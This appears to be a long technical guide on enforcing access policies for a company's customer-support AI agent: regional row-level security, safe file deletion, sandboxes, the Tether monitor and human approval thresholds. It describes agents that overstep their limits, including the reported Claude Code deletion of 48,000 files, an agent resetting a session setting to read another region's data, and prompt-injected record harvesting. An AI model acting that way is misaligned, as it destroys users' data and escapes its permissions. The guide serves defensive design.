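In the design that HKU SPACE reproduces, code on the gateway looks up the user's geography and adds it to the tool's arguments, replacing anything the model wrote there. A Cedar rule then uses the value. This is a sound way to get a trusted fact into a policy engine that can't look things up itself, but the example handles missing information badly. If the user isn't on the list, the code sets the geography to `UNKNOWN`. The printed rules forbid access only for `EU` and `RESTRICTED`, and a broad `permit` covers everyone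 else, so the geography rules don't restrict a user whose geography is unknown. The EU rule covers two tools that return claims but omits `text_to_sql`, which a user could probably use to query the same claims.

A network rule in AWS's *Secure multi-tenant AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore resource-based policies* is safer. It denies a healthcare company's requests unless they come from a named private network, so it also denies requests with no network name. Brindle could similarly deny access unless the region is on a list of known regions.

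### Checking in the tool or in the database

A check inside `get_customer` is easy to write and test. The tool fetches one record, compares two values, and returns the record or a refusal. The refusal can also include a useful explanation for the employee.

Searches are harder to limit by region. Suppose a Dublin employee is looking for Claire Martin, and `search_customers` fetches the first ten Martins and then removes those from other regions. If all ten are in North America and Claire is eleventh, the agent tells the employee that there is no such customer. The tool should therefore include the region in the database query. Every other tool that reads customer data needs the same condition, including tools added later, because one tool without it exposes records from every region.

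Filtering in the database covers every query from the agent's account, including any that the model writes itself. But the agent can't tell a forbidden record from one that doesn't exist. An agent that finds no Louise Martin may offer to create a new account for her, so the tool should warn that the customer could be in another region. Brindle can use both methods, enforcing the limit in the database and explaining it through the tools.

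### Row-level security in PostgreSQL

PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, can hide rows from particular users. This feature is called row-level security, and Brindle could use it as follows:

```sql
ALTER TABLE customers ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
ALTER TABLE customers FORCE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY same_region ON customers
  FOR SELECT TO support_agent
  USING (region = current_setting('app.staff_region', true));
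```

The tools use a database account, or role, called `support_agent`, which also needs ordinary permission to read the table. Before each query, Brindle's program copies the employee's region from the login into a setting called `app.staff_region`. PostgreSQL then tests every row against the expression after `USING`. The `true` at the end makes PostgreSQL return a null (a missing value) instead of an error if the setting doesn't exist.

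According to *Row Security Policies* in the PostgreSQL manual, the database returns a row only if the policy's expression is true. Comparing anything with null gives null, so Paul Martin's row, which has no region, stays hidden from everyone, and a session without a region gets no rows. PostgreSQL normally applies the policy before the query's own conditions. If the agent asks for every customer named Martin, it gets only Claire's row.

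This policy covers only `SELECT`, so the role can't change any rows. Once row-level security is on, PostgreSQL blocks any access that no policy allows.

Some accounts are exempt:

- **Superusers**, the database's administrators, always bypass row-level security.
- **Roles with the `BYPASSRLS` attribute** always bypass it too.
- **The table's owner** normally bypasses it, unless the owner has turned on `FORCE ROW LEVEL SECURITY`.

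The exemption for owners is easy to overlook because many applications create their tables and run their daily queries with the same account. That account owns the tables, so the policy would have no effect on it without the `FORCE` line. `FORCE` doesn't apply to superusers, although Bytebase's *Postgres Row Level Security (RLS)* suggests that it does. The agent's tools should log in with a role that owns nothing and has no special attributes.

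A policy also applies to only one table, so Brindle needs separate ones for invoices and support notes. If a table has several policies, PostgreSQL by default allows a row that satisfies any one of them. Adding a `USING (true)` policy for the same role, perhaps to get a report working, therefore cancels the region limit. A row must satisfy every policy marked `AS RESTRICTIVE`, so these policies work like a `forbid` in Cedar.

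An agent can sometimes learn that a hidden row exists, because PostgreSQL doesn't apply row-level security when it checks that a value is unique. For example, if every customer must have a different email address, an agent that can add customers could try to add one with David Martin's address and learn from the error that he already has an account.

The policy above has a more serious weakness if the agent can write its own SQL. Any database user can change a setting like `app.staff_region`, so the agent could set it to `north_america` and read the other region's records. For a tool that accepts SQL from the model, Brindle should use a separate login for each region:

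```sql
CREATE POLICY europe_read ON customers
  FOR SELECT TO support_europe
  USING (region = 'europe');

CREATE POLICY north_america_read ON customers
  FOR SELECT TO support_north_america
  USING (region = 'north_america');
```

A separate login for each region replaces the `same_region` policy. The tool server chooses the login from the employee's verified region and keeps both passwords where the agent can't read them. With two regions, this is simpler than the setting and probably better for all of Brindle's tools. A company with thousands of separate clients would find so many logins harder to manage.

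### Shared database connections

Opening a database connection takes time, so many companies use a connection pooler, a program that keeps connections open and lends them out. In transaction mode, PgBouncer, a common pooler for PostgreSQL, lends each connection for one transaction at a time, so the next transaction on that connection may belong to another employee.

Suppose the program sets `app.staff_region` to `europe` for the Dublin employee with an ordinary `SET` command. The setting stays on the connection after the transaction ends. PgBouncer then assigns the connection to a session in Chicago, and because of a bug, the program doesn't set the region again. Queries in the Chicago session now return European customers instead of customers in its own region, even though the policy is correct and both logins are valid.

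PgBouncer's *Features* lists `SET` as a command that never works in transaction mode. According to PgBouncer's changelog, before version 1.26.0, released in September 2026, one client could change the setting that determines where PostgreSQL looks for tables, and the change affected later clients on the same connection. The new version tracks more settings for each client, but Citus Data's *PgBouncer Connection Pooler for Postgres Now Supports More Session Vars* (2024) explains that a pooler can track only the settings PostgreSQL reports to it. PostgreSQL normally doesn't report a setting that Brindle invented.

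The program should therefore limit the setting to a single transaction:

```sql
BEGIN;
SELECT set_config('app.staff_region', 'europe', true);
SELECT name, city FROM customers WHERE customer_id = 'C-20418';
COMMIT;
```

Here `true` makes PostgreSQL discard the value when the transaction ends. If the program doesn't set the region for the next employee, the query returns nothing, which is inconvenient but safe. To test this, Brindle can reduce the pool to one connection and alternate requests from Dublin and Chicago, without setting the region for some of them.

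Separate logins avoid the problem because PgBouncer keeps a separate pool for each database user. They also make PgBouncer's own login checks more important. PgBouncer 1.26.1 fixed a flaw that, in some configurations, let an attacker who knew one user's password log in as another user, including a superuser.

### Passing on the employee's own permissions

Many agents access data through a service account, a login that belongs to a program rather than a person. If that account can read every customer's records, only a filter in the surrounding code limits the agent to one region. AWS calls this a single point of failure, because an attacker who misleads the agent or finds a bug in the filter can reach the whole dataset.

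The June 2026 design from AWS gives each request narrow credentials instead. As HKU SPACE reproduces it, a call goes through these steps:

1. The employee logs in, and the agent program sends the login token to the gateway with the tool call.
2. The gateway verifies the token.
3. A small program on the gateway, called an interceptor, reads the employee's group from the token and looks up the data role for that group.
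4. The interceptor obtains temporary credentials for that role and adds them to the request.
5. The policy engine allows or denies the call.
6. The tool queries the data with the temporary credentials, and the data service returns only the rows and columns that the role may see.

At Brindle, the groups would be the European and North American support teams. Even if the model wrote a query for every customer, the data service would return only one region's records.

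The gateway could instead pass the employee's original token to every tool. This is simpler, but the token may work for many services, and a compromised tool could use it on any of them. HKU SPACE's *Implement on-behalf-of token exchange for multi-tenant agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway* describes a related AWS feature that swaps the token for one that identifies the same user but works for only one service.

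In the June design, the interceptor puts the temporary credentials among the tool's arguments, and the policy engine logs the full context of every decision. Brindle should make sure that working credentials don't end up in those logs.

In AWS's department example, the agent's own role has no access to the customer table. For each request, the agent program exchanges the employee's signed token for credentials that last 15 minutes and give access only to the rows for the employee's department. If an administrator forgets to let the credentials carry the department label, the database refuses access.

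The same design is weaker for documents because the search service can't enforce the department limit through AWS's permission system. Instead, the agent program adds a filter to each search. AWS acknowledges this weakness and suggests separate document collections when a company needs stricter isolation. If Brindle makes its notes of customer calls searchable, it should keep a separate collection for each region.

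Even the employee's own permissions may be broader than the task requires. The Dublin employee is allowed to read every European record, so a hostile email could make the agent open them one after another. A limit on lookups would slow this down. Brindle can also hide columns, since PostgreSQL lets an administrator grant access to, for example, customers' names and cities but not their bank details.

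Some agents, such as a nightly job that finds overdue payments, run without an employee login to set their region. Giving the job access to everything would bring back the powerful service account. Brindle can instead run the job twice, once with each region's role.

### Totals, copies and messages

A report that totals payments across all regions may use an account that bypasses the row policy. This can be legitimate, but a total or average over a few people can reveal one person's data. If Louise Martin is Brindle's only customer in Montreal, the average payment in Montreal is her payment. A minimum group size of, say, ten customers helps, but an agent could still request the North American total with and without Montreal and subtract. A tool for such reports should offer a fixed list of totals and not let the model choose the filters.

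Exports create copies that the database no longer protects. If an administrator's script saves all customers to a file in the agent's working folder each night, the agent can read David Martin's details there. Exports for the agent should use the same restricted role as its other queries. Full backups need an account that can read every row, because a backup with missing rows could not restore all the data. PostgreSQL has a setting that makes a query fail with an error if a policy would remove any rows. The agent should have no access to the backup account or its files.

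Caches can bypass the rule. If the program saves the result of `search_customers("Martin")` under the search term alone, a Chicago employee who runs the same search gets Claire Martin's record from the cache. The program has to save the result under both the search term and the region. The same applies to anything the agent remembers between conversations.

Logs and transcripts hold customer data too. A Dublin employee who hands an unfinished conversation to a colleague in Chicago also hands over every record the agent has opened in it. Brindle could start the colleague's session with a summary that a person has checked, or require the colleague to be in the same region. Engineers who maintain the logs may be able to read both regions' data, so the company should leave customer details out of the logs where it can.

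Finally, the agent might read a record with permission and then pass it on with another tool. The region rule allows the Dublin agent to open Claire Martin's record but doesn't cover a later `send_email` call. Emailing the record to a repair company in Chicago would probably also be a transfer under the EDPB's test. A rule on `send_email` could allow only addresses at Brindle and the address on file for the customer whose case is open, with the program looking up both. FORGE's provenance rules could go further by checking which earlier data a message depends on.

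AWS also offers a content filter for this, announced in *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026), which screens the inputs and outputs of tools on its gateway for sensitive data and hostile instructions. Such a filter might detect a bank account number in an email. It is less likely to detect that an ordinary name and address are going to the wrong person, so the limit on recipients is still necessary.

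### Customers who move

Ana Costa moves from Porto to Boston and wants to rent another bicycle. Her record still has the region `europe`, so the Chicago team can't find her. She also has an unpaid invoice from Portugal, which the Dublin team is handling.

If somebody simply changes her region to `north_america`, the Dublin team loses her record before it has settled the invoice. Brindle can make the change and give the European team temporary access through a separate table of exceptions:

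```sql
CREATE POLICY europe_exceptions ON customers
  FOR SELECT TO support_europe
  USING (EXISTS (
    SELECT 1 FROM region_exceptions e
    WHERE e.customer_id = customers.customer_id
      AND e.region = 'europe'
      AND e.expires_at > now()
  ));
```

Exceptions to the regional rule can be kept in a table and applied through a second policy. The main rule doesn't have to change, because PostgreSQL allows access to a row if any ordinary policy permits it. Each exception covers one customer and ends on a set date, and the table can record who approved it. The support roles can read this table but not write to it, so an employee who needs an exception asks someone with the authority to grant one.

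According to PostgreSQL's documentation, a policy that consults another table can briefly use old information. If an administrator withdraws an exception and adds confidential details to the record at the same moment, a query already in progress may return the new details under the old permission. Brindle can avoid this by withdrawing the exception and waiting for running queries to finish before changing the record.

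Changing Ana's region affects her new rental and also lets the Chicago team read her history in Portugal. If that team works for Brindle's American company, this may be a transfer of her European data. Brindle could instead open a new North American record for her and leave the old one in Europe. Her refund limit would then need to apply to both records combined, or she would have two daily allowances.

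An employee who covers both regions at night also needs an exception. Their login can include both regions for that shift, and the program chooses one for each session. An employee from Dublin who travels to Chicago keeps the region `europe`, because Brindle assigns regions by job, not laptop location.

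## Confining file deletion to a directory

Brindle's third rule lets the agent delete files only inside `/srv/agent/work`, the folder for its drafts and exports. No database field records a file's location the way one records a customer's region. The model supplies a path, and the program has to work out which file on the disk it leads to.

### Why comparing text fails

A programmer in a hurry might allow any path that begins with the name of the folder:

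```python
def may_delete(path):
    return path.startswith("/srv/agent/work")
```

Suppose the work folder contains `shared`, a symbolic link to `/srv/company/shared`. A symbolic link points to another file or folder, and the operating system follows it whenever a program uses a path through it. An employee made this one so the agent could read the company's price lists.

| Path in the call | Where it leads | Right answer | Text check |
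|---|---|---|---|
| `/srv/agent/work/drafts/reply.txt` | A file in the work folder | Allow | Allow |
| `/srv/agent/work-archive/2025.csv` | A neighbouring folder | Deny | Allow |
| `/srv/agent/work/../billing/march.csv` | `/srv/agent/billing/march.csv` | Deny | Allow |
| `/srv/agent/work/shared/prices.csv` | `/srv/company/shared/prices.csv` | Deny | Allow |
| `/srv/agent/work` | The work folder itself | Deny | Allow |

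The check allows all five paths but should allow only one. Adding a slash to the end of the prefix would make it reject the neighbouring folder and the path in the last row, but it would still allow `/srv/agent/work/.`, which is another name for the work folder. Refusing every path that contains `..` would protect the billing file, but it would also block a harmless file called `notes..txt`. No check of the path's text can detect that `shared` is a link.

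The text check can also refuse a legitimate call. `/srv/agent/billing/../work/drafts/reply.txt` leads into the work folder but begins with the wrong words.

### Two flaws in a published file server

The prefix and link mistakes have both occurred in software that many developers copied. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, and its maintainers publish reference servers as examples. One of these gives an agent access to files in a list of allowed directories.

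NVD's *CVE-2025-53110 Detail* (2025), an entry in the US government's database of software vulnerabilities, describes a flaw that could let the server give access to unintended files if the start of their path matched an allowed directory. The other flaw, CVE-2025-53109, involved symbolic links inside allowed directories that could lead to files outside them. GCVE (2025), another vulnerability database, classifies this second flaw as a failure to resolve links properly before accessing a file.

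Upgrading the server fixes both vulnerabilities. GitHub's advisories, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-hc55-p739-j48w* (2025) and OSV's *GHSA-q66q-fx2p-7w4m* (2025), list versions before 0.6.3 and 2025.7.1 as affected, while NVD and GCVE give 0.6.4 instead of 0.6.3. All four records list 2025.7.1 as fixed, so anyone running this server should use that release or a later one.

### Resolving the path

A correct check first finds the resolved path, the file's real location after the operating system has followed every link and every pair of dots. It then compares that location with the work folder one component at a time. In Python:

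```python
from pathlib import Path

ROOT = Path("/srv/agent/work").resolve(strict=True)

def may_delete(requested):
    try:
        target = (ROOT / requested).resolve(strict=True)
    except (OSError, RuntimeError, ValueError):
        return False
    return target != ROOT and target.is_relative_to(ROOT)
```

`resolve` finds the file's real location. With `strict=True`, it raises an error if the file doesn't exist, and the function then denies the call. The function also denies the call if the links form a loop.

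`is_relative_to` compares whole path components. The third component of `/srv/agent/work-archive/2025.csv` is `work-archive`, not `work`, so the path is outside the work folder. The function also denies deletion of the billing file and the price list because both resolve to locations outside that folder. `is_relative_to` counts a folder as inside itself, so the function also needs the check `target != ROOT` to stop the agent from deleting the whole work folder.

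The program has to resolve the allowed folder too. If an administrator moves the agent's data to a larger disk and leaves a link at `/srv/agent`, every file will resolve to a path such as `/data/agent/work/drafts/reply.txt`. The program would then block every deletion if it compared these paths with the unresolved `/srv/agent/work`.

Some functions simplify a path's text without checking the disk. Python's `os.path.normpath` turns `/srv/agent/work/shared/../rates.csv` into `/srv/agent/work/rates.csv` by cancelling `shared` against the `..`. But if `shared` is a symbolic link to `/srv/company/shared`, Linux follows the link before applying the `..`, so the original path leads to `/srv/company/rates.csv`. A check built on `normpath` would approve deleting the file in `/srv/agent/work`, and a tool given the original path would delete the one in `/srv/company`.

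The function above blocks deletion of the link `shared` because it resolves to a folder outside the work folder. This is harmless but unnecessary, since Linux would remove only the link and leave the company's folder alone. A link within the work folder can cause the tool to delete the wrong file. If `latest.txt` is a link to `reply.txt`, deleting the resolved path removes `reply.txt` and leaves `latest.txt` as a broken link. The program can avoid both problems by resolving only the folder that contains the file and leaving the final name as it is.

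### Between the check and the deletion

Suppose the check resolves `/srv/agent/work/drafts/march.csv`, finds it inside the work folder and allows the call. Before the tool deletes the file, another program replaces the `drafts` folder with a link to `/srv/agent/billing`. The tool then uses the same path and deletes the billing file for March. An attacker could arrange this, or a script that the agent started earlier could do it by accident.

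Two simultaneous refunds can exceed a cap for the same reason. Checking again just before the deletion shortens the time between the check and the deletion but doesn't eliminate it.

When a program opens a directory, the operating system gives it a directory handle, a number that refers to the directory itself rather than to its name. If someone then renames the directory or puts a link in its place, the handle still refers to the original.

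Since version 5.6, Linux has had a system call (a request from a program to the operating system) that opens a path relative to such a handle. According to its manual page, *openat2(2)*, the option `RESOLVE_BENEATH` makes the call fail if any step of the path leads outside the folder. Linux applies this restriction as it follows the path, so no other program can slip in a link between the check and the opening. The call returns one error if the path leads outside the folder, and another if something moved during the operation and Linux could not be sure that a `..` step stayed inside. In the second case, the program may try again.

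`openat2` only opens files and folders, so the tool needs a second call, `unlinkat`, to delete. In pseudocode:

```
root = open("/srv/agent/work")            # once, when the tool starts

function delete_file(path):               # for example "drafts/march.csv"
    folder, name = split(path)            # "drafts" and "march.csv"
    if name is "" or "." or "..":
        return deny

    handle = openat2(root, folder or ".",
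                     RESOLVE_BENEATH | RESOLVE_NO_MAGICLINKS)
    if handle is an error:
        return deny

    return unlinkat(handle, name)
```

By the time `unlinkat` runs, only a single name with no slashes remains to be looked up, so no link can redirect the call to another folder. If the name belongs to a link, Linux deletes the link and not the file it points to. `unlinkat` also doesn't delete folders unless an extra option is set. If another program moves `drafts` between the check and the deletion, the deletion still happens in the folder that passed the check.

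`RESOLVE_BENEATH` rejects any path that starts with a slash, so the model has to give paths relative to the work folder. The second option in the code blocks magic links, special entries through which Linux exposes running programs and their open files. `RESOLVE_BENEATH` currently blocks them too, but the manual page warns that this may change, so it recommends adding the second option.

A bind mount makes one folder appear inside another without using a link, so blocking it requires a separate option, `RESOLVE_NO_XDEV`. Brindle should include that option if an administrator might mount a shared folder inside the work folder.

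These details are easy to get wrong. The FreeBSD operating system had a similar option with a bug that, according to the manual page, made it effectively insecure, and FreeBSD 13 replaced the option. Brindle's programmers should use a well-tested library if their language has one. A tool that deletes whole folders needs particular care because it has to open each subfolder by handle and remove any link it finds instead of following it.

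### What a shell can destroy

These measures protect files only from `delete_file`. An agent that also has a shell, the program that runs typed commands, can destroy files in many ways that don't look like deletion.

| Command | What it can destroy |
|---|---|
| `cp blank.csv march.csv` | The old contents of `march.csv` |
| `mv draft.txt reply.txt` | An existing file called `reply.txt` |
| `rsync -a --delete new/ exports/` | Every file in `exports` that has no counterpart in `new` |
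| `python tidy.py` | Anything that the script deletes or overwrites |

The `rsync` command makes the `exports` folder match `new`, so if `new` is empty because a network drive has failed to connect, the command empties `exports` too. Ordinary tools can do similar damage without a shell. For example, a `write_file` tool can replace a long report with a blank page. *Agentao* groups deleting with overwriting, sending and publishing as irreversible side effects. Brindle's folder rule should therefore cover every tool that writes files.

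Hard links are also a risk if the agent can overwrite files, and path resolution can't detect them. A hard link is a second name for the same file. If a file has one name in the work folder and another in the billing folder, deleting the first name leaves the file available under the second, but overwriting the file under the first name changes it under the second too. The agent's account should therefore have no permission to write to the billing files under any name.

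Brindle can't rely on searching commands for dangerous words, because a command's text often doesn't determine its effect. `rm -r "$EXPORTS/old"` deletes the `old` folder inside whatever folder the variable `EXPORTS` names. If the variable is empty, the command deletes `/old`, at the top of the disk. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* attributes that loss to a collision between variables. The text of `python tidy.py` doesn't even show whether the script deletes anything.

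In *Tether*, Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) therefore consider it unreliable to judge shell commands by their text. They add that a monitor can't just run the command and watch, because the command may do damage before the monitor can block it.

### Confinement by the operating system

The operating system handles every attempt to change a file, so it can refuse changes outside the work folder no matter which command or script makes them. Brindle can set this up with ordinary accounts, a container or a Linux feature called Landlock.

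The simplest method is to run the agent's shell under an account that can write only to the work folder. On Linux, permission to delete a file depends on the folder that contains it, not on the file. Marking `billing/march.csv` as read-only doesn't prevent its deletion if the agent's account can write to the `billing` folder, so the administrator has to check the permissions on folders as well as files.

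A container gives a program its own view of the disk. With Docker, a common container system, Brindle could run a script like this:

```
docker run --rm --read-only --network none --user 1001 \
  --mount type=bind,src=/srv/agent/work,dst=/srv/agent/work \
  --workdir /srv/agent/work \
  agent-shell python tidy.py
```

The script can change files in the work folder and almost nowhere else. The billing folder doesn't exist inside the container, so the script can't reach it through a link. The agent must not be able to control Docker, or it could start another container with access to the whole disk. If a nightly cleanup job runs outside the container with administrator rights and follows a link the script left behind, the job could delete the billing files.

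Landlock, part of Linux since version 5.13, lets a program give up access rights without an administrator's help. Before starting a shell, the agent program lists the folders it needs and what it may do in each, with separate rights for writing to files, deleting files and deleting folders. Linux applies these restrictions to the shell and every program the shell starts, and none of them can remove the restrictions. On Linux versions before 6.2, Landlock can't stop a program from emptying a file, which loses the contents just as deleting it would. Brindle should check which Linux version its servers run and also keep ordinary file permissions in place.

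Coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can run commands in sandboxes (restricted environments) built on features like these, usually with permission to write to the project folder. Defaults vary with the product, version and operating system, and some settings let a command run outside the sandbox. A short test is more reliable than checking the settings page. The agent's shell should be able to create a file in the project folder but not in the folder next to it.

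A sandbox may cover the shell but not the agent's other tools. It also controls only the local disk. An agent that has network access and finds a key can still delete things at an outside provider, as the agent at PocketOS did.

### Tether

A sandbox that limits writing to one folder can't distinguish a sensible cleanup from a disastrous one inside that folder, and it may block a command that has already changed some files. Tether, a system built by Sistla and colleagues, first runs each command on a disposable copy and applies the changes to the original only if a policy allows them.

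Tether runs the command in a copy-on-write layer, so it doesn't have to duplicate the disk. The command can read the real files, but Linux stores every change in a separate scratch folder. If `tidy.py` deletes 40 drafts and one billing file, all 41 look deleted from inside the layer but remain on the real disk.

While the command runs, Tether records its system calls and translates them into 11 kinds of action, such as reading, copying, deleting and uploading. It treats renaming a file as a copy followed by a deletion, so a rule on deletion also covers `mv`. A local program holds each network request until it passes the policy check. When the command ends, Tether either applies the file changes or discards them.

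In Tether's policy language, Brindle's rule might read:

```
set Work := ["/srv/agent/work/*"]

rule confine_delete : on delete(target)
  if target ∈ Work
  then allow else deny "outside the work folder"
```

The billing file breaks this rule, so Tether would discard everything that `tidy.py` did, including the 40 legitimate deletions. Similar rules would have to cover writing and copying files. Tether can discard file changes, but it can't take back a network request it has already forwarded if the command does something forbidden a second later.

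Like FORGE, Tether uses labels to follow data from one step to the next. In one example, Tether allows an agent to upload a harmless status report. After another command copies the company's confidential inventory into the report, Tether refuses the upload, even though the text of the upload command hasn't changed.

The researchers tested Tether by replaying recorded runs from two collections of programming and system-administration tasks. They counted a blocked run as a false positive if the agent had done only its assigned work.

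| Collection | Ordinary runs | Wrongly blocked | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | 218 | 5 | 2.3% |
| LinuxArena | 1,372 | 69 | 5.0% |

Of the 74 blocked runs, 50 involved changes to protected files that weren't in the task instructions, such as an edit to the system's list of users while installing software. The researchers consider these refusals justified and suggest that Tether could ask the user instead. In another 17, a command opened secret files incidentally, as a search of every file on the disk would. Tether can't determine from the system calls whether the agent used their contents.

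Tether blocked all 344 harmful runs within its scope. For comparison, the researchers tried the model judge in Claude Code's auto mode on the same recordings. With its default rules, the judge caught 91.6 per cent of the harmful runs and wrongly blocked 9.7 per cent of the ordinary ones. When they gave it Tether's policy, its false-positive rate fell to 3.5 per cent, below Tether's overall rate of 4.7 per cent, but it caught only 89.2 per cent of the harmful runs.

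Tether's rates may be optimistic for other companies. The researchers refined their 24 rules by running draft policies on traces from the benchmarks, and they set the labels and permitted locations for each task from its description. A company that wrote a policy once and applied it to unfamiliar work would probably see more false blocks. Because the runs were recordings, the test also couldn't measure whether an agent would have found another way to finish the task after a refusal.

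The main results cover only runs in which Tether could trace every action. The researchers left out runs that relied on outside services they couldn't imitate, and runs with background programs or database queries. Tether's tracer stops when the main command ends, so it misses what a background program does afterwards. It also doesn't model what a query changes inside a database. A stricter policy can refuse all background programs and database queries, but this also blocks legitimate ones.

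File rules also can't check whether a permitted change is a good one. Among the other replayable runs, 28.2 per cent in MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1 per cent in LinuxArena needed a person or a language model to assess the content. If Brindle's agent may edit a price list, Tether won't detect that the new prices are wrong.

The researchers proved that no sequence of allowed actions can break seven properties of their policy, including that protected system files stay unchanged. The proof assumes that Tether translates the system calls correctly, which they tested with randomly generated commands but did not prove. The tracing tool they used slowed their experiments considerably, and they suggest replacing it.

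Brindle can use the main idea without installing Tether. The agent can run a cleanup script on a copy of the work folder, and an ordinary program can compare the copy with the original and list every file the script removed or changed. The program applies the changes only if the list passes Brindle's rules.

### Limiting damage inside the folder

The folder rule allows the agent to delete every file in the work folder. Brindle can limit the damage with a cap on the number of files the agent can delete, a trash folder and snapshots.

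To enforce the cap, the program has to count files, not items in the call. `exports/*.csv` is one item but may match 3,000 files, and a folder may contain any number. The program should expand the pattern, count the matching files and refuse the whole call if there are more than, say, 20. If it deleted the first 20 and then stopped, the employee would have to work out which files were gone. As with refunds, Brindle also needs an hourly or daily cap on total deletions. A person can approve larger deletions.

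With a trash folder, `delete_file` moves the file and a separate job deletes it after, for example, 14 days. The details determine whether this works:

- The trash folder must be outside the work folder, at a location such as `/srv/agent/trash`, where the agent's shell has no permission to write. Otherwise the agent might empty it.
- Each file needs a unique new name, or the second `reply.txt` will replace the first. The tool should record the original path so that an employee can put the file back.
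- The trash folder should be on the same disk volume. Moving a file within a volume only changes its name, but moving it to another volume means copying it and then deleting the original, which can fail halfway.
- The cleanup job needs its own account and must not follow links.

Moving a file to the trash doesn't free any disk space. An agent trying to make room may see that the disk is still full and delete more files, so the tool's response should include when the space will become available. Customers may also ask Brindle to erase their data, so an employee needs a way to permanently delete those files from the trash early.

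`delete_file` can use the trash folder, but `rm` in a shell won't, and neither will a command that overwrites a file. Snapshots, which are read-only records of a folder at one moment, allow recovery in all three cases. File systems such as ZFS and Btrfs can take one almost instantly because they keep the old data when a file changes instead of copying everything in advance. If Brindle takes a snapshot every 15 minutes, a faulty script can destroy at most the last 15 minutes of work, as long as somebody notices before the snapshots expire.

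The agent must not be able to delete the snapshots. An administrator's account should create them, and Brindle should copy them regularly to another machine using credentials the agent can't read. Somebody should also restore a folder occasionally, because an untested backup may be incomplete.

Neither Git nor an agent's undo function is a substitute for confining deletion to a directory. Git normally keeps a project's history in a hidden folder beside the files, so a command that deletes the project can delete its history too. Türkiye Gazetesi's *Yapay zeka ajanı 48 bin dosyayı sildi* reports that, according to the product's documentation, Claude Code's undo function covers changes made with its own editing tools but not files that shell commands delete, move or copy.

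### The report of 48,000 deleted files

In September 2026, a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 of his working files in 103 seconds. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, he had asked for 11 repairs to software that analyses past prices of stock options. He told the agent to work on copies and leave the originals alone. Ten repairs went well. The last one required the agent to delete and rebuild a test copy of the project, called a mirror.

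The mirror contained 614 junctions, Windows folders that point to other folders, and these pointed to the developer's live files. According to Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači*, the agent wrote its own Python script to clear the mirror and included a safeguard against following symbolic links. Windows distinguishes junctions from symbolic links, so the safeguard didn't apply, and the script followed the junctions and deleted what it found. Python has had a separate test for junctions, `os.path.isjunction`, only since version 3.12.

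The script removed 55,550 files, but only the 7,332 that belonged to the mirror were supposed to be deleted. It also destroyed most of the project's local Git data. Git still had a list of 7,221 file paths but could no longer restore their contents. The agent then told the developer, "Craig — stop and read this. I broke something."

All of this comes from the developer's post, which is no longer on Reddit. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, published on 25 September, has "allegedly" in its headline, and TechRadar's longer article includes no statement from Anthropic. News sites in several languages repeated the figures from the same post, so they don't independently confirm it. The explanation is technically plausible and the three file counts add up, but the loss itself, the instructions and the exact time rest only on the developer's account.

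If the account is accurate, the measures in this section would have helped to different degrees:

| Measure | Would it have helped? |
|---|---|
| A path check in a deletion tool | No, because the agent deleted the files with its own script |
| Permission to write only to the mirror | Yes, because the operating system would have refused to delete the live files |
| Permission to write to the whole project | Not if the live files were part of that project |
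| A trial run on a disposable copy | Yes, if the copy covered the live files too and a rule protected them |
| A cap on the number of files | Only if it applied to the script, for example after a trial run |
| A trash folder | Only if the script had used it |
| Snapshots on another machine | They wouldn't have prevented the loss, but they would have made it recoverable |

A cap of 20 deletions would also have blocked the legitimate cleanup of 7,332 files, and the developer might have switched it off. A better rule for this task would have compared the 7,332 files the mirror itself held with the 55,550 deletions a trial run would have listed.

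The script deleted about 540 files a second, too fast for anyone to step in. Most Reddit users blamed the developer for having no copy on a remote service such as GitHub. Infobae's *Un agente de IA de Claude borra miles de archivos en segundos* (2026) also distinguishes a Git repository from an independent backup. With a remote copy, he could have restored everything he had uploaded, but not his changes since the last upload or files he had told Git to ignore. Developers often leave large data files out of Git, so in a project built on such files, the ignored ones could be a substantial share of the 48,218.

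## Deciding which calls go to a person

Brindle's deletion cap refuses any call that matches more than 20 files, but occasionally an employee wants to delete 300 old exports. For such cases, the program needs to be able to hold a call and ask a person, as well as allow or deny it. Asking takes someone's time, and people tend to approve whatever they are shown, so Brindle has to choose which calls to send to a person.

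### Allow, ask or deny

*Agentao*, which describes a program for running agents under a company's own control, defines the decision as a function:

D(tool, arguments, state, policy) = allow, prompt or deny

"Prompt" means asking a person. The state includes the mode the agent is running in, such as read-only. The function goes through its checks in a fixed order and stops at the first one that gives an answer:

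1. Deny the call if it belongs to a short list of operations that are never safe.
2. Deny it if the agent is in read-only mode and the tool can change something.
3. Deny it if it matches a prohibition set for this run.
4. Apply the first matching rule among those the company has written, whether that rule allows, prompts or denies.
5. If none matches, apply the first matching rule of the current mode.
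6. If there is still no match, prompt if the tool's settings require confirmation, and otherwise allow the call.

Because the absolute prohibitions come first, no later rule can relax them, and reviewers never see a request that has to fail anyway.

In step 4, only the first matching rule counts. If Brindle wrote "allow refunds requested by supervisors" above "deny refunds over €200", the limit would never apply to a supervisor's agent. (In Cedar, the order of the two rules wouldn't matter.) Hard limits therefore belong in the first three steps. Step 6 is also too permissive for Brindle, since it allows a registered tool that no rule mentions unless the tool's settings require confirmation. For tools that move money or destroy data, the last step should be to deny the call.

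When the answer is "prompt", the program that runs the agent asks a person whether to allow the call and waits for a yes or no. The model takes no part in this and receives only the outcome. After a refusal, it also receives an instruction not to attempt the same action in another way.

A scheduled job runs when nobody is available to approve a call. In one example in *Agentao*, a program produces a daily digest unattended, so the company chooses the permitted tools in advance, and the run reports a failure if a call is refused. Brindle's nightly job for overdue payments should likewise treat "ask" as "deny" and leave the request for an employee to read in the morning. *Agentao* describes a design but includes no measurements of how well it works.

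### Thresholds for three tools

Brindle might divide its calls like this:

| Tool | Allow | Ask | Deny |
|---|---|---|---|
| `issue_refund` | The customer's refunds today come to €50 or less, including this one | They come to more than €50 but no more than €200 | They come to more than €200, or this is the fourth refund today |
| `get_customer` | Up to 30 different records an hour, all in the employee's region | 31 to 100 records an hour in that region | More than 100 an hour, or any record from another region without an exception |
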